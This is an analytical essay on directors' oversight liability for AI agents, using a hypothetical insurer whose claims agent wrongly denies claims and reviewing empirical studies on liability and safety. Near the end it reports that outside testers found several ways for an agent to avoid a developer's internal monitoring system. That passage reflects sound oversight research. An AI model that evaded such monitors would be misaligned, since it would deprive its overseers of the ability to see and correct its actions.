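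The company should still pay for the controls, which cost $3 million and save it $4 million in expected losses. Directors who put the company first would do so without any threat of suit. Liability matters more when the people in charge give the company's losses too little weight, perhaps because their bonuses depend on this year's profit and they expect to leave before anything goes wrong. If the insurer's leaders count only half of those losses, the controls are worth $2 million to them, plus $0.36 million in avoided liability. The total of $2.36 million is less than the $3 million cost, so they leave the agent as it is.

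The example probably overstates the pressure on directors, since earlier settlements suggest that the insurer would recover only about $8 million to $20 million. If a surviving suit cost less than $30 million, even the records would not be worth their cost unless directors also wanted to avoid the strain and publicity of a suit. The 30% chance that a suit survives is also uncertain. According to a law firm's comment in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, courts used to dismiss almost every oversight claim but have let more proceed in recent years.

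### If judges could tell which controls work

Now suppose that judges ignore the paperwork and can tell whether the controls work. A suit has a 10% chance of surviving if the controls work and 50% if they don't. Records then have no legal value. Expected liability is $1.2 million without controls (4% × 50% × $60 million) and $0.12 million with them (2% × 10% × $60 million). The controls save $1.08 million in liability, three times as much as before. Leaders who count half of the company's losses would value the controls at $3.08 million and pay for them.

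Liability alone would still not justify the cost of controls. Even if every suit survived against a company without working controls and none survived against a company with them, controls would save only $2.4 million in liability. The threat of a suit can change a close decision, but most of the justification has to come from the losses the company itself would avoid.

If judges were wrong about the controls in a quarter of cases, a suit would have a 20% chance of surviving against a company with working controls and a 40% chance against one without. The liability savings from controls would fall to $0.72 million, and the same leaders would again refuse to pay for them.

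Such mistakes are likely because judges see only the companies where something went wrong. If half of insurers had these controls, a third of the failures would still happen at insurers that had them. A judge who took a failure as proof of bad controls would be wrong about all of those insurers. Delaware judges avoid this error by declining to assess the quality of a company's controls, but that leaves records as the main evidence.

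### Cosmetic compliance

In many areas of US law, a company can reduce its liability by showing that it had an "effective" compliance programme. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec pointed out in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that companies can easily imitate the signs of an effective programme, while courts and regulators struggle to tell whether a programme works, especially after the event. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore reduce its penalty without changing its behaviour.

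These signs can lower a company's fine under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, adopted in 1991. The guidelines multiply a convicted company's base fine by between 0.05 and 4, depending on how culpable it was, and an effective compliance programme can cut the fine by up to 60%. When Krawiec wrote, the required features included a written code, training, monitoring, a way to report violations and a senior person in charge. A court can check for most of these by reading documents. The insurer could have all of these features in place for its claims agent and still not know how many claims the agent wrongly denied.

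According to Krawiec, the law deters misconduct too little, and honest companies pay for programmes they don't need because they would face harsh penalties without them when a violation eventually occurred. She adds that laws leave gaps, such as what counts as "effective", and that lawyers, consultants and compliance staff help to fill them in ways that benefit themselves and the companies. Early drafts of the guidelines gave no credit for compliance programmes. Business groups lobbied hard for that credit, and some people in the industry called the final version "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991".

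Krawiec thinks most managers want to prevent violations. Her main subject is the liability of companies, but her argument may apply even more strongly to directors, because a Delaware judge mainly considers whether the board tried, while a judge sentencing a company has to consider whether its compliance programme was effective.

### How companies' habits become the legal standard

Companies can also influence what judges regard as compliance, without trying to deceive anyone. Lauren Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), call this legal endogeneity and describe it in employment discrimination law. The law forbids discrimination but leaves employers to decide how to comply. They adopt anti-harassment policies, evaluation procedures and grievance procedures, which people inside the organisations, and later judges, come to see as signs of compliance. A court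 may treat a grievance procedure as evidence of fairness without asking whether employees are too afraid to use it.

Krieger, Best and Edelman later examined a representative sample of federal opinions in discrimination cases from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, they report that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of such procedures. Judges may look less closely at the procedures when an employee's case is weak for other reasons, so this does not prove that the procedures decided the cases.

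The same thing could happen with AI agents. If most large companies adopt the committees, policies and inventories that law firms and consultants recommend, judges may come to assume that any honest board has an AI committee. A board with a committee would then look diligent even if the committee never asked how often the agents were wrong.

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) discusses Edelman's 2016 book on the subject and addresses when symbolic structures might be effective. They might help if employees can use them. An engineer worried about the claims agent could take the problem to an AI committee that the board created mostly for show, and its members might find the warning hard to ignore.

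### Bainbridge's criticism of the duty

Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, is more concerned that directors will take too many precautions because they perceive a risk of liability, even though he accepts that the actual risk is probably small. In *Don’t Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending It to ESG Oversight* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), he argues that Caremark was wrong from the outset. Chancellor Allen was approving a settlement, so nobody could appeal, and Bainbridge thinks this allowed Allen to misread the Delaware Supreme Court's earlier precedent and ignore the good reasons behind it. In his view, later courts made matters worse by moving the oversight duty from care to loyalty.

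He was opposing proposals to extend the duty to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals that companies pursue voluntarily. He predicted that outside experts and consultants would then decide how much a board should measure and manage, because following their "best practices" would be the only sure protection from a lawsuit. A Legal 500 article likewise predicted that boards would spend more time documenting their compliance with ESG principles.

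Delaware judges have mostly avoided that extension. But Bainbridge's prediction could still come true for AI agents where the law is vague, because a board that cannot tell what a regulator expects may find it safest to copy a consultant's checklist.

Krawiec and Bainbridge could both be right about the insurer, which might pay for unnecessary records and still refuse to pay for the controls it needs. Bainbridge's argument points towards a narrower duty of oversight. In the example, abolishing the duty would remove the legal incentive to pay for records, but also the smaller incentive to pay for controls.

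### How liability could still make agents safer

Shapira argues that courts try to distinguish a genuine effort from "going through the motions", whereas the example assumes that judges take records at face value. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), a company with persistent accounting problems had an audit committee and an outside auditor, but the court let a reporting-system claim proceed because the committee met only sporadically, and only after regulators forced it to. In the case about AmerisourceBergen's pharmacy subsidiary, the board had hired a law firm to investigate, but later minutes never mentioned the firm's findings.

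Judges have also looked at whether controls produced results. In a separate case about AmerisourceBergen's opioid sales, the directors pointed to three in-depth reviews of its controls. Vice Chancellor Laster wrote that "three instances are better than none", but he found them insufficient given the other allegations. The controls had identified a minuscule number of suspicious orders. He dismissed the suit for another reason, and the Delaware Supreme Court later revived it. A judge could similarly question the insurer's monitoring system if it almost never found a wrongful denial. A judge would find it much harder to distinguish a system that catches half of the agent's errors from one that catches 90%.

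Shapira also expected emails and messages to expose companies' manufactured paper trails, since lawyers can polish formal minutes afterwards. Delaware's 2025 limits on records demands have weakened this safeguard.

The threat of a lawsuit can also help officers who want to spend money on safety. The insurer's head of claims may have to compete for $3 million with colleagues who promise new sales. A written warning that the agent is breaking the law would make it riskier for directors to refuse the money. This may work best when directors overestimate their risk of liability, which is the effect Bainbridge dislikes.

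Liability could change norms even if directors never pay damages. In the 2026 Boeing ruling, Zurn quoted an earlier description of the duty as "a prod towards the greater exercise of care". Judges explain what they expect of directors even when they dismiss a suit, as Glasscock did in the SolarWinds case. Shapira adds that directors want to avoid the stress of testifying and the embarrassment of having internal documents made public, which insurance can't prevent.

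A new norm may only produce more paperwork. Shapira observes that law firms have published many memos advising companies to document their compliance more carefully. If directors conclude from these memos that good oversight means keeping detailed minutes, their AI agents will be no safer.

Shapira's best answer is that documentation can itself bring bad news to the board. Directors who fear a suit ask for written reports on awkward subjects, and the compliance staff who write them are more likely to discover violations early. For example, a report to Boeing's board committee described a test in which the company deliberately left debris in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find it, and managers had to run that test before they could write about it.

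In the insurer's case, someone would have to count the agent's errors before reporting them to the board. If the extra attention led managers to fix enough faults to lower the yearly chance of failure from 4% to 3.5%, the company would save $1 million a year, more than three times the cost of the records.

### Why directors might prefer not to know

Regular reporting is directors' best defence against a reporting-system claim, but it can also give them the knowledge that shareholders must prove in a red-flag claim.

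Suppose the insurer's board is considering an independent test of the claims agent. The board has good records, so if the agent fails, a suit has a 5% chance of surviving. If the test reveals a serious fault and the board does nothing, the chance rises to 60%. After a failure, expected liability is $3 million if the board never ordered the test and $36 million if it ignored the result.

Directors have little to fear from the test if they are certain they would fix any fault. They may not be certain, because they may not know what the repair would cost, and switching off the agent might mean rehiring hundreds of people. A general update on the company's use of AI would be safer for them, because it would show that they are trying to oversee the agent but wouldn't tell them anything they would have to act on.

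Shapira considers this kind of wilful blindness the main problem that the reporting-system claim should solve. Directors who hold a lot of company stock gain from higher profits, and they can deny responsibility if they never learn how the company earned them. He believes courts have countered this incentive by inferring bad faith from a board's silence about a critical risk. But that inference is much less of a threat to a board that receives bland reports, because they show that a reporting system exists and contain no clear warning. A decision not to order a test may also leave no record.

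The 2026 Boeing ruling should make directors less afraid of routine reporting, but it is less reassuring for a board that has received a clear finding that an agent is breaking the law.

Legal advice can also help directors avoid unwelcome knowledge. Shapira reads a 2023 ruling on Walmart's opioid sales as probably protecting directors whose advisers say the company is obeying the law, but not those whose advisers say it is breaking the law and will face only a small penalty. He expects boards to seek advice confirming that they comply. A letter with such advice might protect the insurer's directors even if the lawyer who wrote it had never seen a test of the agent.

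Fixing a problem can also create evidence against directors. Boeing established a safety committee after the second 737 MAX crash, and the court took this as a sign that the board had previously lacked proper oversight. Walmart promised in an opioid settlement to improve its controls, and that promise also counted against its directors and officers. Shapira fears that boards will respond by offering regulators more of shareholders' money and fewer changes.

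If the insurer started checking random denials after a failure, shareholders could argue that it should have done so earlier. But refusing to add the checks would leave the directors more exposed to liability if the agent failed again. Boeing's reforms later helped its directors win the suit over the door plug.

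## Does the evidence show that oversight liability makes companies safer?

Some evidence suggests that oversight liability makes companies safer, but much of it is disputed and none of it concerns AI agents. Researchers have studied how the liability of directors and officers affects product recalls, workplace injuries and pollution. There is stronger evidence that companies become safer when someone independent checks what they actually do, which is a reason to tie directors' legal protection to such checks.

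### When states made shareholder suits harder

Researchers cannot randomly choose which boards are exposed to lawsuits, so they look for legal changes that approximate random assignment. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states passed universal demand laws, which abolish the demand futility exception and so require a shareholder to always ask the board to sue first. The board usually refuses, and judges tend to accept the refusal. Delaware has no such law, but Texas does, and the Texas law now applies to Tesla and Coinbase.

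The studies compare companies incorporated in these states with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after each law. Suppose injuries fall from 8 to 7.5 per 100 workers at companies covered by a new law, and from 8 to 7 at similar companies elsewhere. A researcher would conclude that the law caused 0.5 extra injuries per 100 workers. That conclusion is sound only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

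Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *The Boeing Lesson*, applied this method to over 30 years of data and found that companies covered by the laws were almost 30% less likely to announce a product recall. Those that did recall products waited about 50% longer, according to *How laws that prevent directors being sued …* (2024). The researchers found no improvement in product quality that explained the drop in recalls. They did not measure how many people the unrecalled products injured.

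Workplace safety also seems to have worsened after the laws, especially at companies with weak governance and in industries with few union members (Wang, 2021, *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health*). Gong, Guo and Wang (2023) later studied the same question in a finance journal, in *Shareholder litigation and workplace safety*. Executives may also have become less careful about their own conduct. *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?* (Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma, 2025) reports that their trades in company shares became more profitable and that they sold more before bad earnings news.

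The results on pollution contradict each other. *Litigation pressure and pollution* (Ahmed and Mertzanis, 2025) studied S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2020 and estimated that greenhouse gas emissions were 48% higher after the laws. *Shareholder litigation and carbon emissions* (Treepongkaruna, Boonlert-U-Thai and colleagues, 2025) used the same laws and found that carbon emissions were 19% lower. Few companies published their emissions before the early 2000s, and most of the 23 states had passed their laws by then, so neither study could have made many good before-and-after comparisons.

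*Shareholder litigation rights and ESG controversies* (2022) is also evidence against the idea that suits deter misconduct. It found that controversies over companies' environmental, social and governance conduct fell by 41% after the laws. The proposed explanation is that managers who feel safe from suits avoid contentious projects because they prefer a quiet life. If so, a board with less fear of suits might deploy fewer risky AI agents. But *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* found that companies covered by the laws spent more on research and produced more valuable patents, which seems inconsistent with that explanation. Its findings also suggest that the threat of suits may discourage useful experiments along with reckless ones.

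### Did the laws reduce shareholder suits?

All of these studies assume that universal demand laws made suits less likely. *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption on derivative suits against US public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found that the laws had no meaningful effect. Toynbee, one of the researchers, explains in a 2021 summary with the same title that such suits were rare in the states that passed the laws, before and after they did so. Shareholders could still go to court over a board's refusal to sue, and some states didn't enforce the demand requirement.

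States also tended to pass these laws as part of a larger revision of their corporate law. A change in recalls or injuries might therefore be due to another part of the revision, or to something unrelated around the same time.

The data behind this criticism start in 1996, so they miss the states that passed their laws earlier, beginning with Georgia in 1989. Executives might also have become less careful because they felt safer from lawsuits, even if the number of suits hardly changed. Donelson and colleagues looked for changes in accounting, disclosure, pay and governance that would support this explanation. They found some, but the results disappeared after small adjustments to the method, and several of the changes had begun before the laws passed. They did not test recalls or injuries, so the criticism does not refute the findings on those outcomes, but it is a good reason not to rely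 on the exact percentages.

### Injuries after Delaware made officers more accountable

A study of Delaware's own law is more useful here, although it concerns officers, not directors. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court made clear that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared injuries at workplaces owned by Delaware companies with injuries at similar workplaces owned by companies from other states, using 10,901 yearly records from 2006 to 2011.

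After the ruling, the injury rate at the Delaware companies fell by 0.64 per 100 full-time workers relative to the others, or about 8% of the average rate. Severe injuries fell by 11%. The improvement appeared about a year later, and only at companies where none of the executives in charge of risk, compliance, law or finance sat on the board. Executives who were also directors already owed these duties, so this pattern is what one would expect if the ruling caused the change.

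The drop was larger at companies that already had a company-wide system for managing risk. Shen and colleagues infer that executives began to enforce rules they had neglected. If they are right, liability can lead companies to enforce the risk rules they already have, provided that the people who run the system can be held liable.

There are several reasons for caution. The injury data cover only two full years after the ruling, during the recovery from a financial crisis. All the affected companies were incorporated in Delaware, so anything else that happened to Delaware companies in those years could look like an effect of the ruling. Employers also reported their own injuries, and executives made more nervous by the ruling might have reported fewer. Shen and colleagues partly answer this objection with a separate measure based on safety fines and controversies, which also improved and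 stayed better for about four years. It is still a little surprising that a ruling about a failed sale would change factory safety, especially because Delaware did not confirm that officers had a duty of oversight until 2023.

Boards can affect safety as well. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) compares companies that had to change their boards with other companies. Relative to the others, the companies that had to change saw injury rates fall by 9%, and their workplaces became 17% less likely to violate safety standards. They also spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. These gains were larger where labour lawsuits and press coverage were a greater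 threat. However, the rule changed who sat on boards rather than directors' liability.

Suits against companies may deter more than suits against directors. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 87 prominent environmental suits against leading companies between 2002 and 2020, and found that other companies in the same industry cut their toxic releases by 16.9%. A large judgment against one insurer over an AI agent could likewise lead its competitors to test their own agents, even if no shareholder sued a director.

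### What has happened since the Blue Bell ruling?

There appears to be no study of whether the 2019 Blue Bell ruling, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reduced recalls or violations, or even increased compliance spending. Shiman's study of Caremark cases covers court decisions, not injuries or accidents.

The effect of *Marchand* would be hard to measure. The ruling applied to every Delaware company at once, and law firms gave much the same advice to companies in other states, so researchers lack a good comparison group. The pandemic began nine months later and disrupted workplaces, factories and safety inspections. Researchers could easily count new safety committees on boards, but an increase would not show that anyone was safer.

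Another Delaware ruling exposed directors to more litigation over pay. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) reports that some companies responded by changing who sat on their compensation committees, apparently to improve oversight, but that the ruling lowered companies' value overall. Because earlier studies had found that weaker liability also lowered value, the post suggests an optimal amount of liability. That amount would be optimal for shareholders, but people harmed by a company might well prefer more liability.

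### Do compliance programmes reduce violations?

The evidence is thin. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their workplace safety violations and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations. However, companies with bad records may adopt more elaborate programmes, which would hide a real benefit.

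*Nothing to fear* (Haga, Huhtamäki and colleagues) found that companies with a stronger corporate culture had fewer safety violations and smaller fines. The study used software to measure culture. A board cannot simply adopt a culture as it would a programme. Well-run companies may also be better at both culture and safety, without one causing the other.

Inspections have much better support. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson used California's practice of choosing some workplaces for safety inspections at random, which allows a fair comparison. They found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Inspectors check the machines themselves as well as the company's policy on them. For the invented insurer, the equivalent would be someone who examines a random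 sample of the claims agent's denials.

### Boeing's safety culture after the reforms

Boeing is the best-known test of whether an oversight suit can reform a company. Its 2021 settlement required changes to how the board oversaw safety, and a door plug blew out of one of its aircraft in January 2024. Companies commonly agree to governance reforms to settle derivative suits. *Understanding Shareholder Derivative Lawsuits* (Lometti and Lorant, 2022) lists Alphabet, Pinterest and Wynn Resorts among the others that have done so. Lometti and Lorant's law firm brings these suits, and they describe the promised reforms without reporting what changed.

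After the two earlier crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The Federal Aviation Administration's panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. It had done most of its work before the door plug blew out, so hindsight had less influence on its findings.

The panel found that Boeing's written procedures for managing safety followed the recognised international and American frameworks. But the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, and many employees did not understand their part in the system. The panel also described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of employees who did certification work for the FAA, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate, though the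 panel thought retaliation was still possible.

NTSB accident investigators traced problems with Boeing's process for removing parts at the factory back at least ten years and found that repeated attempts to correct them had failed. The instructions were unclear, and workers learned much of the job informally from colleagues. The safety committee of Boeing's board could receive regular reports on quality while factory workers were still unsure when they had to record opening a door plug.

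These findings are good evidence that important controls were not working. The accident alone is much weaker evidence. Suppose the reforms either halved the chance of a serious manufacturing accident over a few years, from 20% to 10%, or did nothing. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after one accident, put the chance that the reforms halved the risk at one in three. That is a substantial drop from one in two, but it is far from proof that the reforms failed.

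To measure the effect of the reforms, one would need a second Boeing without them but with the same inexperienced workers, supplier and production targets. Comparing Boeing before and after the reforms can't isolate their effect, because the pandemic and a long halt in deliveries also changed the company. One also can't credit the lawsuit with every improvement, because the board created its safety committee in 2019, before the suit had survived a motion to dismiss, and the FAA, Congress and the Justice Department were all pressing for change. The dismissal of the second suit in 2026 settled a question about the directors' good faith and doesn't show what effect the reforms or the first suit had.

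### Do insurers monitor the boards they cover?

Baker and Griffith interviewed people throughout the American market for directors and officers (D&O) insurance for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007). They found that insurers did not monitor companies' governance while a policy was in force, even though insurers pay for most settlements. Insurers also did little to control legal costs after a suit began.

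Managers buy the insurance with the company's money, partly to protect themselves, and can switch insurers if one becomes intrusive. Several insurers usually share a large company's cover, so an insurer that paid for careful monitoring would also save its competitors money.

Insurers consider governance when they set prices. In a study of Canadian companies published in 2000, John Core found that those with weaker governance paid higher premiums. But the premium is a small expense for a large company, and a slight increase is unlikely to persuade a board to slow down an AI agent that saves millions of dollars.

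The interviews are almost 20 years old, and AI could give insurers a reason to change. But the W. R. Berkley exclusion suggests that insurers could take the cheaper option of refusing the risk without examining it. Insurers of steam boilers have long employed engineers to inspect the equipment they cover. A D&O insurer could likewise ask for the error rate of a company's AI claims agent before renewing a policy, and charge much more if the company did not know it.

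### Who should test the agent?

If judges cannot tell whether controls work, the law could make directors' protection depend on an assessment by someone who can. Most simply, judges could treat regular independent testing, reported directly to the board, as strong evidence of good faith. Delaware judges could do this without new legislation.

Test results can depend heavily on how testers are chosen, paid and checked. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For some of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met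 the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

Both groups of plants were audited and could have shown a court a full set of reports. An AI tester chosen and paid by the insurer's head of claims would have the same conflict of interest as the ordinary auditors in Gujarat. A board committee could hire the tester instead, though directors who fear bad news might not choose the strictest one. A regulator or an industry body could avoid that problem by assigning testers.

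### Named officers and pay clawbacks

The *Gantler* study offers some support for naming an officer responsible for each important agent, as British financial firms already do for their main activities. The officer would need the power to stop the agent and a budget for checking it, because otherwise the appointment would only determine who is blamed for a failure.

A pay clawback lets a company recover an executive's bonus after a failure. Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover some executive pay after they correct their accounts, even if the executive was not at fault. The rule does not cover safety failures. The insurer could adopt its own version, under which the head of claims would return any bonus based on savings from denials that later proved wrongful. D&O insurance would be less of an obstacle here than in a suit, because the executive would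 be returning pay rather than paying damages.

Clawbacks can also lead executives to replace one kind of bad behaviour with another. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that executives at companies with clawbacks manipulated their accounts less but were more likely to raise profits by cutting useful spending, such as research. A clawback triggered by reported errors would give the head of claims a reason to find fewer errors. The clawback would work better if someone outside the department counted them.

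### Safe harbours based on test results

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company or person who meets a stated condition. Ohio has had one since 2018 that gives a company sued over a data breach a defence to some claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Showing that a programme conforms is easier than showing that it works, and the insurer could probably satisfy a similar rule for AI while its agent was wrongly denying claims.

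A stricter rule would protect directors only if the agent had passed a recent independent test. Suppose the tester checks 20 denials and passes the agent if no more than one is wrong. An agent that wrongly issues 20% of its denials would pass about 7% of the time. If the insurer could run the test five times and submit only the best result, the chance would rise to 30%. With 400 denials and the same 5% limit, the agent would almost never pass. The rule should therefore require a large sample and disclosure of every attempt, and a pass should expire when the vendor changes the model.

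Delaware directors would gain little from passing a hard test to qualify for a safe harbour. They already have most of the protection it would offer, because even a mediocre reporting system usually defeats an oversight claim. To make the test worth passing, lawmakers would have to make directors outside the safe harbour easier to sue, perhaps by letting shareholders recover for gross negligence. Companies could respond by reincorporating in Texas or Nevada, so a Delaware legislature worried about departures is unlikely to try this.

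Hoffmann and colleagues propose a smaller change for states with universal demand laws: shareholders could again argue demand futility in consumer safety suits. This would restore the threat of a lawsuit but would not give judges better evidence about whether a company's controls work.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Two AI developers have let outsiders examine their controls much more closely than an ordinary auditor would. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

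Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some control over what their assessors publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These assessors depend on the consent of the companies they examine, unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers and report to a government.

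Early results show both the value and the limits of outside access. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR reported that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reported that, when testing began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by trial and error. A policy report could have described the system as fully in place despite these gaps. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run.

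In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

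Redactions would matter less for a board, since directors could read the full report and a court could review it in private. The insurer could give one outside tester, rather than six resident experts, continuing access to its claims agent and logs, and require the tester to send findings to the board and management at the same time. Directors would then find it hard to avoid learning about a serious fault, and a judge in a later case would have better evidence than board minutes.
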